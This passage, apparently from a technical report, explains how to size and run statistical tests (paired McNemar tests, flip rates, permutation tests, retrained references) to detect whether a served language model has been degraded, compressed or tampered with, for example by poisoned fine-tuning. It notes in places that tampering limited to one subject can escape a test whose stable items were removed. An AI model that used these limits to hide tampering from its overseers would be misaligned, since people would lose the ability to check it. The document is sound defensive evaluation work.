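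Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into many variants. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. This raises the number of items needed to detect a one-point gap from 14,749 to about 113,000.

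The standard deviation increased by a factor of 3.5, more than the 2.8 that the design effect predicts. The 100-template samples used up much of the available pool, which made their scores unusually stable. Qiu found much weaker grouping on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two of those projects were equivalent to about 26 tasks chosen at random.

Miller gives an intermediate case, MGSM, whose 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error that accounts for this grouping was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the test set gives about as much precision as 700 independent questions. For a model at 90% accuracy, the minimum detectable effect is about 4.9 points, compared with 2.5 if all 2,500 questions were independent.

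Many language models choose their words partly at random, so averaging several answers to each question removes some of the noise. In an example of Miller's where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Counting four answers to each of 1,000 questions as 4,000 items would therefore overstate the test's power.

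### Rates near zero

The same formula applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including whether an answer is unsafe. In the earlier comparison of models with unsafe-answer rates of 1% and 0.5%, the variances are small (0.0099 and 0.0050), but the gap is small too. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.014875/0.005² ≈ 4,670 prompts per model, which matches the published two-sided figure. Telling 99% accuracy from 99.5% takes the same number, because the formula gives the same result for errors as for correct answers.

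*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the source of that figure, also calculates the power of eight public sets of safety prompts to detect this difference. None reaches 80%. Power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. These figures are for a one-sided test. By the formula, a two-sided test on 2,100 questions has only 47% power. The unsafe rates are assumed, and only the number of prompts is taken from each set, so the results reflect the sets' size and not their quality.

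Comparing models takes far fewer prompts when the behaviour is more frequent. If the rates are 8% and 4%, the formula gives 550 prompts per model, and half of the eight sets have enough prompts for the one-sided test. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000 prompts per model. Making both rates ten times smaller multiplies the number of prompts by about ten, because the variance shrinks along with the gap. If the baseline stayed fixed and only the gap became ten times smaller, the number would grow by a factor of about a hundred.

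Putting an upper limit on one model's rate takes far less data than comparing two models. A model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of giving none in 299 independent prompts. Seeing no unsafe answers in 299 prompts is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1% on prompts of that kind. Telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes more than 15 times as many prompts.

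### When the normal curve is a poor guide

The formula assumes that measured accuracies follow a normal curve. This assumption works well with thousands of items and a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers, but badly with small test sets, especially when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

A model with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of answering all 100 items of a small test correctly. When it does, the usual standard error is √(1 × 0/100) = 0, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true value. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test sets for models with accuracies anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

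The approximation can also make a test too cautious. If two models are both 99% accurate and each answers 100 items, they give about two wrong answers in total. The smallest significant result is four wrong answers from one model and none from the other, so the real false-positive rate is a little over 1% instead of the intended 5%. The test therefore misses more real gaps in accuracy.

Bowyer and colleagues decline to set a minimum number of items for using the normal curve safely, because it depends on the case. For a single accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval, which stays reasonable near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with an explicit starting assumption about the accuracy.

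For power, the most reliable check is a simulation. Card and colleagues describe a general procedure, which for two accuracies works as follows:

1. Choose the two true accuracies, the number of items per model, the test and the false-positive rate.
2. Draw a number of correct answers for each model from a binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in *n* independent tries.
3. Run the test on the two simulated scores and record whether it reports a difference in the right direction.
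4. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of runs that report such a difference is the power.

With accuracies of 90% and 89% and 14,749 items per model, the simulated power should be close to 80%. With ten thousand repetitions, the standard error of this estimate is 0.4 percentage points. When both accuracies are set to 90%, the share of repetitions with a significant difference in either direction estimates the false-positive rate, which should be close to 5%.

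A simulation can also include features that the formula leaves out. For example, if the items come in groups, the user can give the items in each group a shared difficulty before drawing the answers. The library by Chandrahas offers both the formula and a simulation.

### Why a significant result from a small test exaggerates the gap

Suppose a tester compares two models on 1,000 items each when their true accuracies are 90% and 89%. The standard error of the difference is 1.37 points, so the measured gap is significant only if it is at least 2.7 points, which happens about 11% of the time. As in the earlier example with a single model, only samples in which chance has enlarged the gap pass the cut-off. Significant gaps average about 3.3 points in size, more than three times the true gap, and about 3% of them make the worse model look better.

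With 14,749 items per model, significant results exaggerate the gap by only about 12%. Most gaps now pass the cut-off, so the significant ones are nearly a fair sample of all measured gaps. Card and colleagues found the same pattern in a paired test for a true gap of two points. Increasing the test from 500 to 2,000 items raised power from about 25% to nearly 80% and cut the exaggeration in significant results from a factor of 1.9 to 1.1. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an extreme case from the statisticians Gelman and Carlin, a study with 6% power whose significant results exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and had the wrong sign 24% of the time.

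The exaggerated estimate can also make the next test too small. If the tester plans a follow-up to detect a loss of 3.3 points, the formula gives 1,480 items per model. That follow-up has about 14% power to detect the true one-point loss, so it will probably find nothing significant, and the tester may dismiss a real loss as a false alarm. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* describes the same sequence in medicine, where an inflated early result leads to a confirmatory trial that is far too small.

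A tester can avoid this by planning for the smallest gap that would matter, regardless of the gap an earlier test measured. The confidence interval also shows that the true gap could be much smaller than the measured one. If the two models scored 90.0% and 86.7% on 1,000 items each, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 0.5 to 6.1 points, which includes the true gap of one point.

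## How much is saved by giving both models the same items?

When two models of about 90% accuracy answer the same items, a test can need as few as 1,000 items to detect a one-point gap, compared with 14,750 per model for an unpaired test. The number needed depends on how often one model is right where the other is wrong. If that happens on 10% of items, the test needs about 7,800. The test requires both models' results on every item, because total scores don't show where one model is right and the other wrong.

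### Only the disagreements count

Suppose the reference model and the suspect model answer the same 1,000 items and get 900 and 890 right. A two-by-two table sorts the items by whether each model answered correctly.

| | Suspect model right | Suspect model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model right** | 885 | 15 |
| **Reference model wrong** | 5 | 95 |

A flip is an item that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a study of compressed language models. The 1,000 items here include 15 losses, which only the reference model gets right, and 5 gains, which only the suspect model gets right, so the flip rate ψ is 20/1,000, or 2%.

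The other 980 items add the same amount to both scores, so they don't affect the gap between them. That gap is (15 − 5)/1,000, or one percentage point. If both models had also solved the 95 items they both got wrong, their scores would have been 99.5% and 98.5%, still one point apart.

An unpaired test uses only the totals, so its standard error includes the chance that one model got easier items, which can't happen when both models get the same items. The unpaired test's standard error is 1.37 points and its p-value is 0.47.

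### From the flip rate to a sample size

Give each item a difference score *D*, which is 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 if the models agree. The average of *D* is the accuracy gap δ. The square of *D* is 1 for every flip and 0 for every other item, so its average is the flip rate ψ. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which gives

variance of *D* = ψ − δ².

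The standard error of the measured gap is √((ψ − δ²)/*n*). Putting this into the earlier argument about cut-offs gives the number of items both models must answer:

*n* = (*z*(α/2) + *z*(β))² × (ψ − δ²)/δ²

For a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the multiplier is again 7.85. The next table compares the results with those of the unpaired test at a reference accuracy of 90%.

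| Gap (percentage points) | Flip rate 1.3% | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 10% | Unpaired, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | impossible | 429 | 865 | 1,772 |
| 2 | impossible | 974 | 1,955 | 3,839 |
| 1 | 1,013 | 3,917 | 7,842 | 14,749 |
| 0.5 | 4,074 | 15,690 | 31,388 | 57,760 |

Two cells are impossible because the flip rate can't be smaller than the gap.

This formula gives the same variance as the unpaired test when the two models make their mistakes independently. With accuracies of 90% and 89%, the flip rate would then be 0.90 × 0.11 + 0.10 × 0.89 = 18.8%, and the variance would be 0.188 − 0.0001 = 0.1879, as in the unpaired calculation. Pairing helps whenever the flip rate is below 18.8%, as it will be if the models tend to get the same items wrong.

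At a fixed flip rate, detecting a gap half as large still takes about four times as many items. But milder tampering may also cause fewer flips. If the gap falls from one point to half a point and the flip rate falls from 10% to 5%, the number of items needed only doubles, from 7,842 to 15,690.

Counting flips also helps explain the formula. With a one-point gap and a flip rate of 10%, 55% of flips are losses and 45% are gains. Telling that ratio from an even split takes about 784 flips, the number expected among 7,842 items. At a flip rate of 5%, the split is 60 to 40 and about 196 flips are enough. At a flip rate of 1.3%, 88% of flips are losses and about 13 are enough.

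The formula agrees with an earlier simulation by Card and colleagues, in which 2,000 items gave nearly 80% power to detect a two-point gap at a 10% flip rate. The formula gives 1,955 items for the same gap and flip rate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) tested the formula on real results from three pairs of language models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. In 1,000 random samples of the prescribed size for each pair, the paired test detected the gap 80% to 83% of the time.

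Some software takes the correlation ρ between the two models' results as input instead of the flip rate. For two models of nearly equal accuracy, the paired test needs about 1 − ρ times as many items as the unpaired test. Kotawala warns that applying this factor to a figure that includes only one model's variance gives half the required number of items. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, for example, the mistake gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

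The items must also be independent, or the user must correct for groups as before. In a paired test, the correction depends on whether the differences between the models cluster within groups. Kotawala compared two models on MMLU-Pro and found a gap of 6.6 points that came mainly from particular subjects. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after correcting for the 14 subjects. Tampering that damages one subject could increase the required number of questions in the same way. The correction treats the subjects as a sample from many possible ones, so it is too strict for a user who cares only about those 14.

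### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for this design is one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. With *b* losses and *c* gains, its statistic is

(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*).

The result is significant at the 5% level if this statistic exceeds 3.84, which is 1.96 squared. In the example, the statistic is (15 − 5)²/20 = 5.0 and the p-value is 0.025.

The exact form of the test uses a coin-toss calculation instead of the normal approximation. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is 21,700/1,048,576, or 2.07%. A two-sided test doubles this, so the p-value is 0.041. The unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.47 on the same data.

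The same two scores could have come from 55 losses and 45 gains. The gap would still be one point, but 55 heads in 100 coin tosses is unremarkable, and the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.37. With five or fewer flips, the result can't be significant at the 0.05 level even if every flip is a loss. Five losses and no gains give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, while six losses and no gains give 0.031.

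The exact test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% even with few flips, but it has slightly less power. Kotawala simulated several versions of McNemar's test on 500 items, in settings where the formula predicts 80% power. The median power was 79% for the original test and 76% for the exact one. The two can disagree when the p-value is close to 0.05. For example, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open language models, differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, with a p-value of 0.049 in the original test and 0.054 in the exact one. The user should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

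### What flip rate to expect

The flip rate is the hardest input to guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for two different models, as when a provider substitutes one for another. The rule is based on more than 100,000 pairs of language models. If each model answers each question once and their accuracies are close to *p*, the variance of the difference is usually about *p*(1 − *p*). That is half the unpaired variance, so pairing roughly halves the number of items needed. At 90% accuracy, the flip rate would be about 9%, and detecting a one-point gap would take about 7,100 items. Kotawala found a similar saving across 40 comparisons of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The unpaired test needed 1.3 to 5.4 times as many items as the paired test, with a median of 2.15.

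A model and an altered copy of it usually agree more often, though not always by much. Dutta and colleagues compressed language models with six quantisation schemes and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than two points, but up to 13.6% of items flipped. Flips were generally less common in larger models and on easier tasks. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of questions in MMLU but 3% to 6% in PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

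One explanation for why losses and gains nearly balance is the margin, the difference between the probabilities a model gives to its first and second choices. Compression changes these probabilities slightly, which is enough to swap two choices that were nearly tied. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so they change more often. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of right ones. Some of the wrong answers that change become right, which offsets the losses.

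Image classifiers show the same pattern. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted a network called ResNet-50 to 8-bit arithmetic and tested it on 7,854 images. The converted version lost 114 right answers and gained 102, which is a flip rate of 2.8% and a gap of 0.15 points. (Rane reports a higher rate of 4.1% because it includes images that changed from one wrong label to another.)

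The number of items needed also depends on how the model answers. Kübler and colleagues ran MMLU-Pro in its usual form and in one where the model writes out its answer. For a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 10% in the usual form and 21% with written answers. A paired test on written answers would therefore need about twice as many items to detect the same accuracy gap.

Most of these altered models are compressed copies. Poisoned fine-tuning changes the weights differently and may produce a different flip rate, so a defender should measure the rate in a small pilot. If 25 of 500 pilot items flip, the estimate is 5% with a standard error of about one point. The defender can then choose the final number of items and keep the pilot results, as long as the choice depends only on the total number of flips. If there is no accuracy gap, that total does not predict what share of the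 flips are losses, so using it does not raise the false-positive rate, whereas looking at the direction of the flips first would.

### Detecting losses below one point

Kübler and colleagues show how sensitive a paired test can be. They used the one-sided exact test to compare altered versions of four language models with the originals on six benchmarks, with a total of 25,282 items. The p-values below come from pooling all the items into one test set.

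| Model and change | Flip rate | Loss (percentage points) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same set-up run again | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one processor instead of eight | 2.4% | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different type of processor | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different serving software | 2.8% | −0.08 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit floating-point copy | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
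| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit integer copy | 4.2% | 0.61 | 0.000013 |
| Mistral Small 24B, 4-bit weights | 10.6% | 0.87 | 0.000013 |

The first four changes should have made no difference, and none produced a significant loss in accuracy, but they flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of items. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. In a long answer, one changed word can lead to a different conclusion. When the researchers ran the same set-up twice, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model writes out its solutions.

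The 8-bit cache and attention setting stores the model's memory of the text so far, and does the calculations that use it, at lower precision. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it caused 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. An unpaired test of the same scores gives a p-value of 0.036 one-sided and 0.07 two-sided. The paired p-value is roughly 2,000 times smaller than the unpaired one-sided value.

The 8-bit floating-point copy flipped almost as many items, 2,201 against 2,283, but its 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains nearly cancelled out. A high flip rate therefore doesn't imply a loss of accuracy, although it may itself be a sign of tampering.

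With all the items treated as one test set, the smallest significant loss was 0.29 points, on the 70-billion-parameter model. This model's test excluded MATH because of a scoring problem, leaving 20,282 items. There were 453 losses and 395 gains. Pairing lowered the one-sided p-value from 0.28 to 0.025, but the evidence is still much weaker than for the 0.79-point loss. A two-sided test would give a p-value just over 0.05. If the true loss were 0.29 points, a one-sided test with this many items would detect it only about 63% of the time.

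The researchers flagged a model if any of three ways of combining the benchmarks gave a p-value below 0.05. Allowing any of the three to trigger a flag raises the chance of a false alarm. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one of the three gave a p-value of 0.076. The same rule flags a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights, which lost only 0.11 points and had a p-value of 0.21 when all the items counted as one test set.

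### Why a 0.2-point loss has no single sample size

Kübler and colleagues conclude that there is no general answer to how many items are needed to detect a 0.2-point loss with 95% probability. The number depends on the flip rate, which varies with the model and the alteration.

For a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power, the multiplier is (1.645 + 1.645)² = 10.82. The 8-bit cache setting flipped about 4% of items on the larger Llama model and 9% on the smaller one. At these rates, a 0.2-point loss takes:

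- 10.82 × (0.04 − 0.000004)/0.000004 ≈ 108,000 items at a flip rate of 4%
- 10.82 × (0.09 − 0.000004)/0.000004 ≈ 243,500 items at a flip rate of 9%

With 25,282 items and a flip rate of 9%, the power to detect such a loss would be only 28%.

Flips are the only items that carry information, but when the gap is fixed, more flips make a loss harder to detect because the extra losses and gains cancel out and add only noise. If the proportion of losses among the flips stays the same instead, more flips make detection easier because the gap grows as well. For example, when 60% of flips are losses, a flip rate of 5% gives a one-point gap, which takes 3,917 items to detect, while a flip rate of 10% gives a two-point gap, which takes 1,955.

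### Removing items that never flip

Items on which the models agree take time to run but contribute nothing to McNemar's statistic. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. To find such items, they ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the written-answer form of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its choice of words. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions.

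They then compared two altered models with the original, first on all the questions and then on a reduced set of 6,807. (The published counts don't quite match, since removing 5,604 questions would leave 6,428.)

| Altered model | Flips in the full set | Flips in the reduced set | Share of flips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 (20.5%) | 2,116 (31.1%) | 86% |
| 8-bit cache and attention | 1,864 (15.5%) | 1,662 (24.4%) | 89% |

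The reduced set has 43% fewer questions but keeps most of the flips. Selecting those questions takes ten runs through MMLU-Pro, which produce about 120,000 answers. The reduced set saves about 5,200 answers per suspect model, so it reduces total computation only after about 23 suspect models. Removing items on which the models agree also makes the gap between them look larger than it would on ordinary data.

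When testing for tampering, the bigger risk is removing the wrong items. The method assumes that an alteration will change the answers the model was already unsure of. Rane found that this held for conversions that preserved accuracy. In one case, 84% of the changed decisions were among the 10% of images on which the original model had the smallest margins. The assumption held less well for two networks that lost accuracy in conversion, because many of their confident decisions changed too.

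Tampering could also affect items the original model always got right, for example by damaging its knowledge of one subject. If the defender has removed those items, the test can't detect the loss. Even ordinary compression flipped the results on some of the removed items, including 356 in the 4-bit model. The defender can reduce the risk by keeping a random sample of the stable items and weighting each one more heavily to represent those removed. If the defender needs only one comparison, the full set is safer.

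### Scores that vary between samples

So far each item has had a single right-or-wrong result from each model. Miller gives a general formula that also covers models whose results change from one attempt to the next:

*n* = (*z*(α/2) + *z*(β))² × (ω² + σ²_A/*K*_A + σ²_B/*K*_B)/δ²

A model's expected score on a question is its average over endless attempts. ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' expected scores. σ²_A and σ²_B measure how much a single attempt varies around the expected score for models A and B, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the number of attempts each model makes per question. If each model answers each question once and is marked right or wrong, the three variance terms add up to ψ − δ², and the formula becomes the earlier one.

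The scores in Miller's example are probabilities, so they don't vary between attempts. The example uses ω² = 1/9, so detecting a three-point gap with 80% power takes 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03² ≈ 969 questions. The 1/9 appears to be a slip. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have a variance of 1/12. That makes ω² equal to 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, so the test needs 727 questions. A correlation of one-third would give 969.

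If the same models give right-or-wrong answers, σ² is 1/6 for each. The test then requires 3,634 questions with one attempt per question, or 1,018 with ten. The ten-attempt test needs 10,180 answers per model, nearly three times as many as the single-attempt test. Repeated attempts therefore save labelled questions but require more computation, which is a good trade for a defender with little test data and cheap access to both models.

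Wang measured these sources of variation and found that randomness between attempts usually contributes more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, the difference between two typical models near 50% accuracy must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, or to 2–4 points with many attempts per problem. The gain can be larger for closely related models. For two versions trained from the same starting point, averaging 36 attempts would cut the standard error on SWE-bench Verified to about a quarter.

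Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, isn't a reliable substitute. Miller warns that it can change the model's expected scores or turn variation between attempts into variation between questions, which averaging over repeated attempts can't remove. In Wang's results for CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total noise was similar at a low and a high temperature.

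Repeated attempts at a question are not separate items, so the user must average them before comparing the models. McNemar's test doesn't work for averaged scores, so Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test:

1. Subtract the suspect model's average score from the reference model's on each question, and take the mean of these differences.
2. Reverse the sign of each difference at random, as if the two models' scores had been swapped, and take the mean again.
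3. Repeat the second step thousands of times. The p-value is approximately the share of these random means that are at least as large as the real one.

The same test works for graded scores, and it can detect losses for which right-or-wrong scores give much weaker evidence. In one experiment, an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B answered TruthfulQA questions, and its answers had an average similarity to the correct answers of 58.2%, compared with 59.2% for the original model's. The p-value was 0.0014 with the graded scores, but 0.047 when the researchers counted each answer as right or wrong.

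### Who can run a paired test

A paired test is possible only if the defender can run the reference model on the test items or has its saved result for each one. The items, prompts and scoring rules must be the same for both models. Saved results from different hardware or software are still useful, but may add a few flips. If harmless differences raised the flip rate from 5% to 7%, detecting a one-point gap would take 40% more items.

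Results for individual items are often harder to find than overall scores. Chandrahas used an unpaired test for the MMLU ranking because only the models' overall accuracies were public. Kotawala could use paired tests because the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had released its results for each question. Wang urges other leaderboards to release theirs too.

In 2020, Card and colleagues faced this problem with GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They wanted to know what gain a future model would need to show, but they had no results from such a model. They used the test predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often two models of given accuracies agree, then calculated the minimum detectable effect of a paired test against the best model of the time.

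| GLUE task | Best accuracy in May 2020 | Test items | Average gain in papers claiming a new best (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 94.5% | 147 | 1.72 | 5.26 |
| MRPC | 92.0% | 1,725 | 0.63 | 1.62 |
| SST-2 | 97.2% | 1,821 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| RTE | 91.7% | 3,000 | 3.89 | 1.23 |
| QNLI | 97.5% | 5,463 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| MNLI (matched) | 91.6% | 9,796 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
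| QQP | 91.0% | 390,965 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

For SST-2, their method predicts a flip rate of about 2.5%, and pairing lowers the smallest detectable gain from 1.34 points to 1.02. Even with pairing, the three smallest test sets could not reliably detect gains of the size papers were reporting.

A flip rate estimated in this way is enough to plan the test, but running McNemar's test requires the actual numbers of losses and gains. Someone who has only a published accuracy figure therefore can't run a paired test. Customers of an API can prepare for one by saving the model's answer to every test item while they still trust the service.

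## What should the suspect model be compared with?

The best reference is a stored copy of the untampered weights, because the user can run it on the same items and settings as the suspect model. Comparing the suspect model with a published accuracy figure requires fewer items than an unpaired test, but only if the figure is exact and the user can reproduce the developer's test. A user who has neither reference can retrain the model from its recipe, but models trained from the same recipe differ in accuracy, and adding test items doesn't remove that difference.

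### A published accuracy figure

Suppose the developer reports 90% and the user treats that figure as exact. Only the suspect model's score then varies by chance. By the earlier argument about cut-offs, the number of items needed to detect a fall to 89% is

*n* = (1.960 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.89 × 0.11))²/0.01² ≈ 7,250.

This is about half the 14,750 items per model that an unpaired test needs, and the user runs only one model.

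The saving disappears if the developer measured the 90% on a modest number of items. A score of 90% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.95 points. If a user with 7,250 different items treated that score as exact, they would find a significant difference for about half of all untampered models instead of 5%. Adding the developer's standard error to the calculation restores the 5% rate, but the user then couldn't reliably detect a gap below 2.80 × 0.95 ≈ 2.7 points, even with unlimited new items. A user who tests the model on exactly the developer's items avoids most of this error, since both scores depend on the same questions.

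### Test settings that look like tampering

More items don't help if the user and the developer ran the test differently, for example with a different mix of questions. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, were particularly hard for the 22 language models it tested. If a model scores 20 points lower on chemistry than on other subjects, raising chemistry's share of the test by five percentage points lowers the overall score by one point.

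The prompt format can change accuracy far more. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of asking MMLU questions. In the standard format, the model sees the four options and picks a letter. In the other, it isn't shown them, and the evaluator checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the first format and 60.6% in the second. Smaller changes to the prompt can still imitate a one-point loss. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that accuracy on MMLU questions ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

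Temperature can also shift a score. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 1. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is 66.7%. At a temperature of 0, it always gives its more likely answer, which is correct whenever that chance is above one-half, so its expected score is 75%.

The grading script can create a gap by marking correct answers wrong because of their format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek and asked them to end each answer with a line in a set format. One fine-tuned model scored 83.3% on mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original, but it left out the line in 18% of its answers. Among answers that included the line, the fine-tuned model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%. This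 comparison could hide a real loss if the fine-tuned model tended to leave out the line on harder questions. In the same study, 12 fine-tuned models all scored lower than the original on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the same questions were asked in a more constrained format, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

### A stored copy of the right weights

A user with a stored copy can run the paired test, but if they also have the suspect model's weights, they can compare hashes instead. The accuracy test is therefore most useful when the suspect model runs on someone else's machines, though the provider may add its own instructions or sampling settings.

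Even with matching settings, random word choice and rounding leave some noise. Rounding flipped up to 2.8% of items in the harmless reruns described earlier, but the effect can be larger. In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the same base model scored between 65.62% and 67.76% on different machines, a difference of 13 answers on the study's 608 mathematics items. A net loss of 13 would be significant under McNemar's test if 43 or fewer items flipped, about 7% of the total. A user who compares the suspect model with results saved from another machine therefore risks a false alarm.

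Random word choice matters most on small test sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the worst results on tests of 30 and 40 questions. (Independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the largest figures probably describe a range.)

The user can measure this noise before testing the suspect model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a null test, which compares two independent sets of answers from the same model. The difference should be zero within the margin of error. If it isn't, something in the test set-up is creating a gap. The null test also shows how many flips to expect from an untampered model. Kaplan cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version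 gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

### Models retrained by the same recipe

Sometimes no trusted copy exists, but the user knows the training data and method, as when a company pays a provider to train a model. The user can then train a reference model. But training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so the suspect model would differ from the reference even if nobody had tampered with it.

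Let *s* be the standard deviation of accuracy among models trained by the same recipe. The suspect model's accuracy then has variance *s*², and the average of *m* reference models has variance *s*²/*m*. With so many test items that sampling error is negligible, the minimum detectable effect is

δ = 2.80 × *s* × √(1 + 1/*m*).

With one reference model, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is 2.80 × √2 × *s*, however many items it uses, where *s* is the standard deviation of accuracy between training runs. If *s* is 0.3 points, this limit is 1.2 points. Ten references lower it to 0.88 points, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 0.84, because the suspect model is still a single training run.

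The number of items grows quickly as the gap approaches the limit. For one reference, it is

*n* = (ψ − δ²)/((δ/2.80)² − 2*s*²).

If *s* is 0.3 points and the flip rate is 10%, detecting a two-point gap takes about 3,000 items, versus 1,955 when the suspect model is compared with a stored copy. Detecting a 1.3-point gap takes about 28,000 items instead of 4,600.

These formulas assume that the user knows *s*. A user who estimates it from the reference models needs wider cut-offs, based on the *t*-distribution instead of the normal distribution. With ten references, a difference must be at least 2.4 times the estimated *s* to be significant, compared with 2.1 times a known *s*. With three references, it must be at least 5.0 times the estimated *s*, compared with 2.3 times a known *s*.

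### How much retrained models vary

Madaan and colleagues trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters, changing only the random initial weights. At the end of training, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, 0.39 on PIQA and 0.87 on ARC-Challenge. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports that HellaSwag accuracy was relatively stable across 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds, while accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly.

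Repeating only part of the training gives a smaller spread. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a model's training three times, on different data each time. The three models' average scores on ten tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. This probably understates the spread from full retraining, since the models shared the first 90% of their training.

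Fine-tuning can be much less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned a model with five seeds on each of several language tasks. Scores on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, had a variance of 18.2, or a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model three times, and the models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 items. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The lowest-scoring model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of the spread came from answer format. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of training at low numerical precision, trained one recipe three times to measure the noise and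 warns that three runs may understate it.

The spread also depends on the task. When *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* repeated one recipe with a new seed, scores changed by at most 0.19 points on tests of whether the model had kept its earlier abilities, but by 2.14 to 2.47 points on mathematics. A user therefore needs to measure *s* for the recipe and test set in question.

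Even this measured spread may overstate how much the models' true accuracies differ. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 image classifiers with the same recipe, and their accuracies on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. But models that did well on one half of the images scored barely above average on the other half. Each model got a different set of borderline images right, which by itself would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points in true accuracy.

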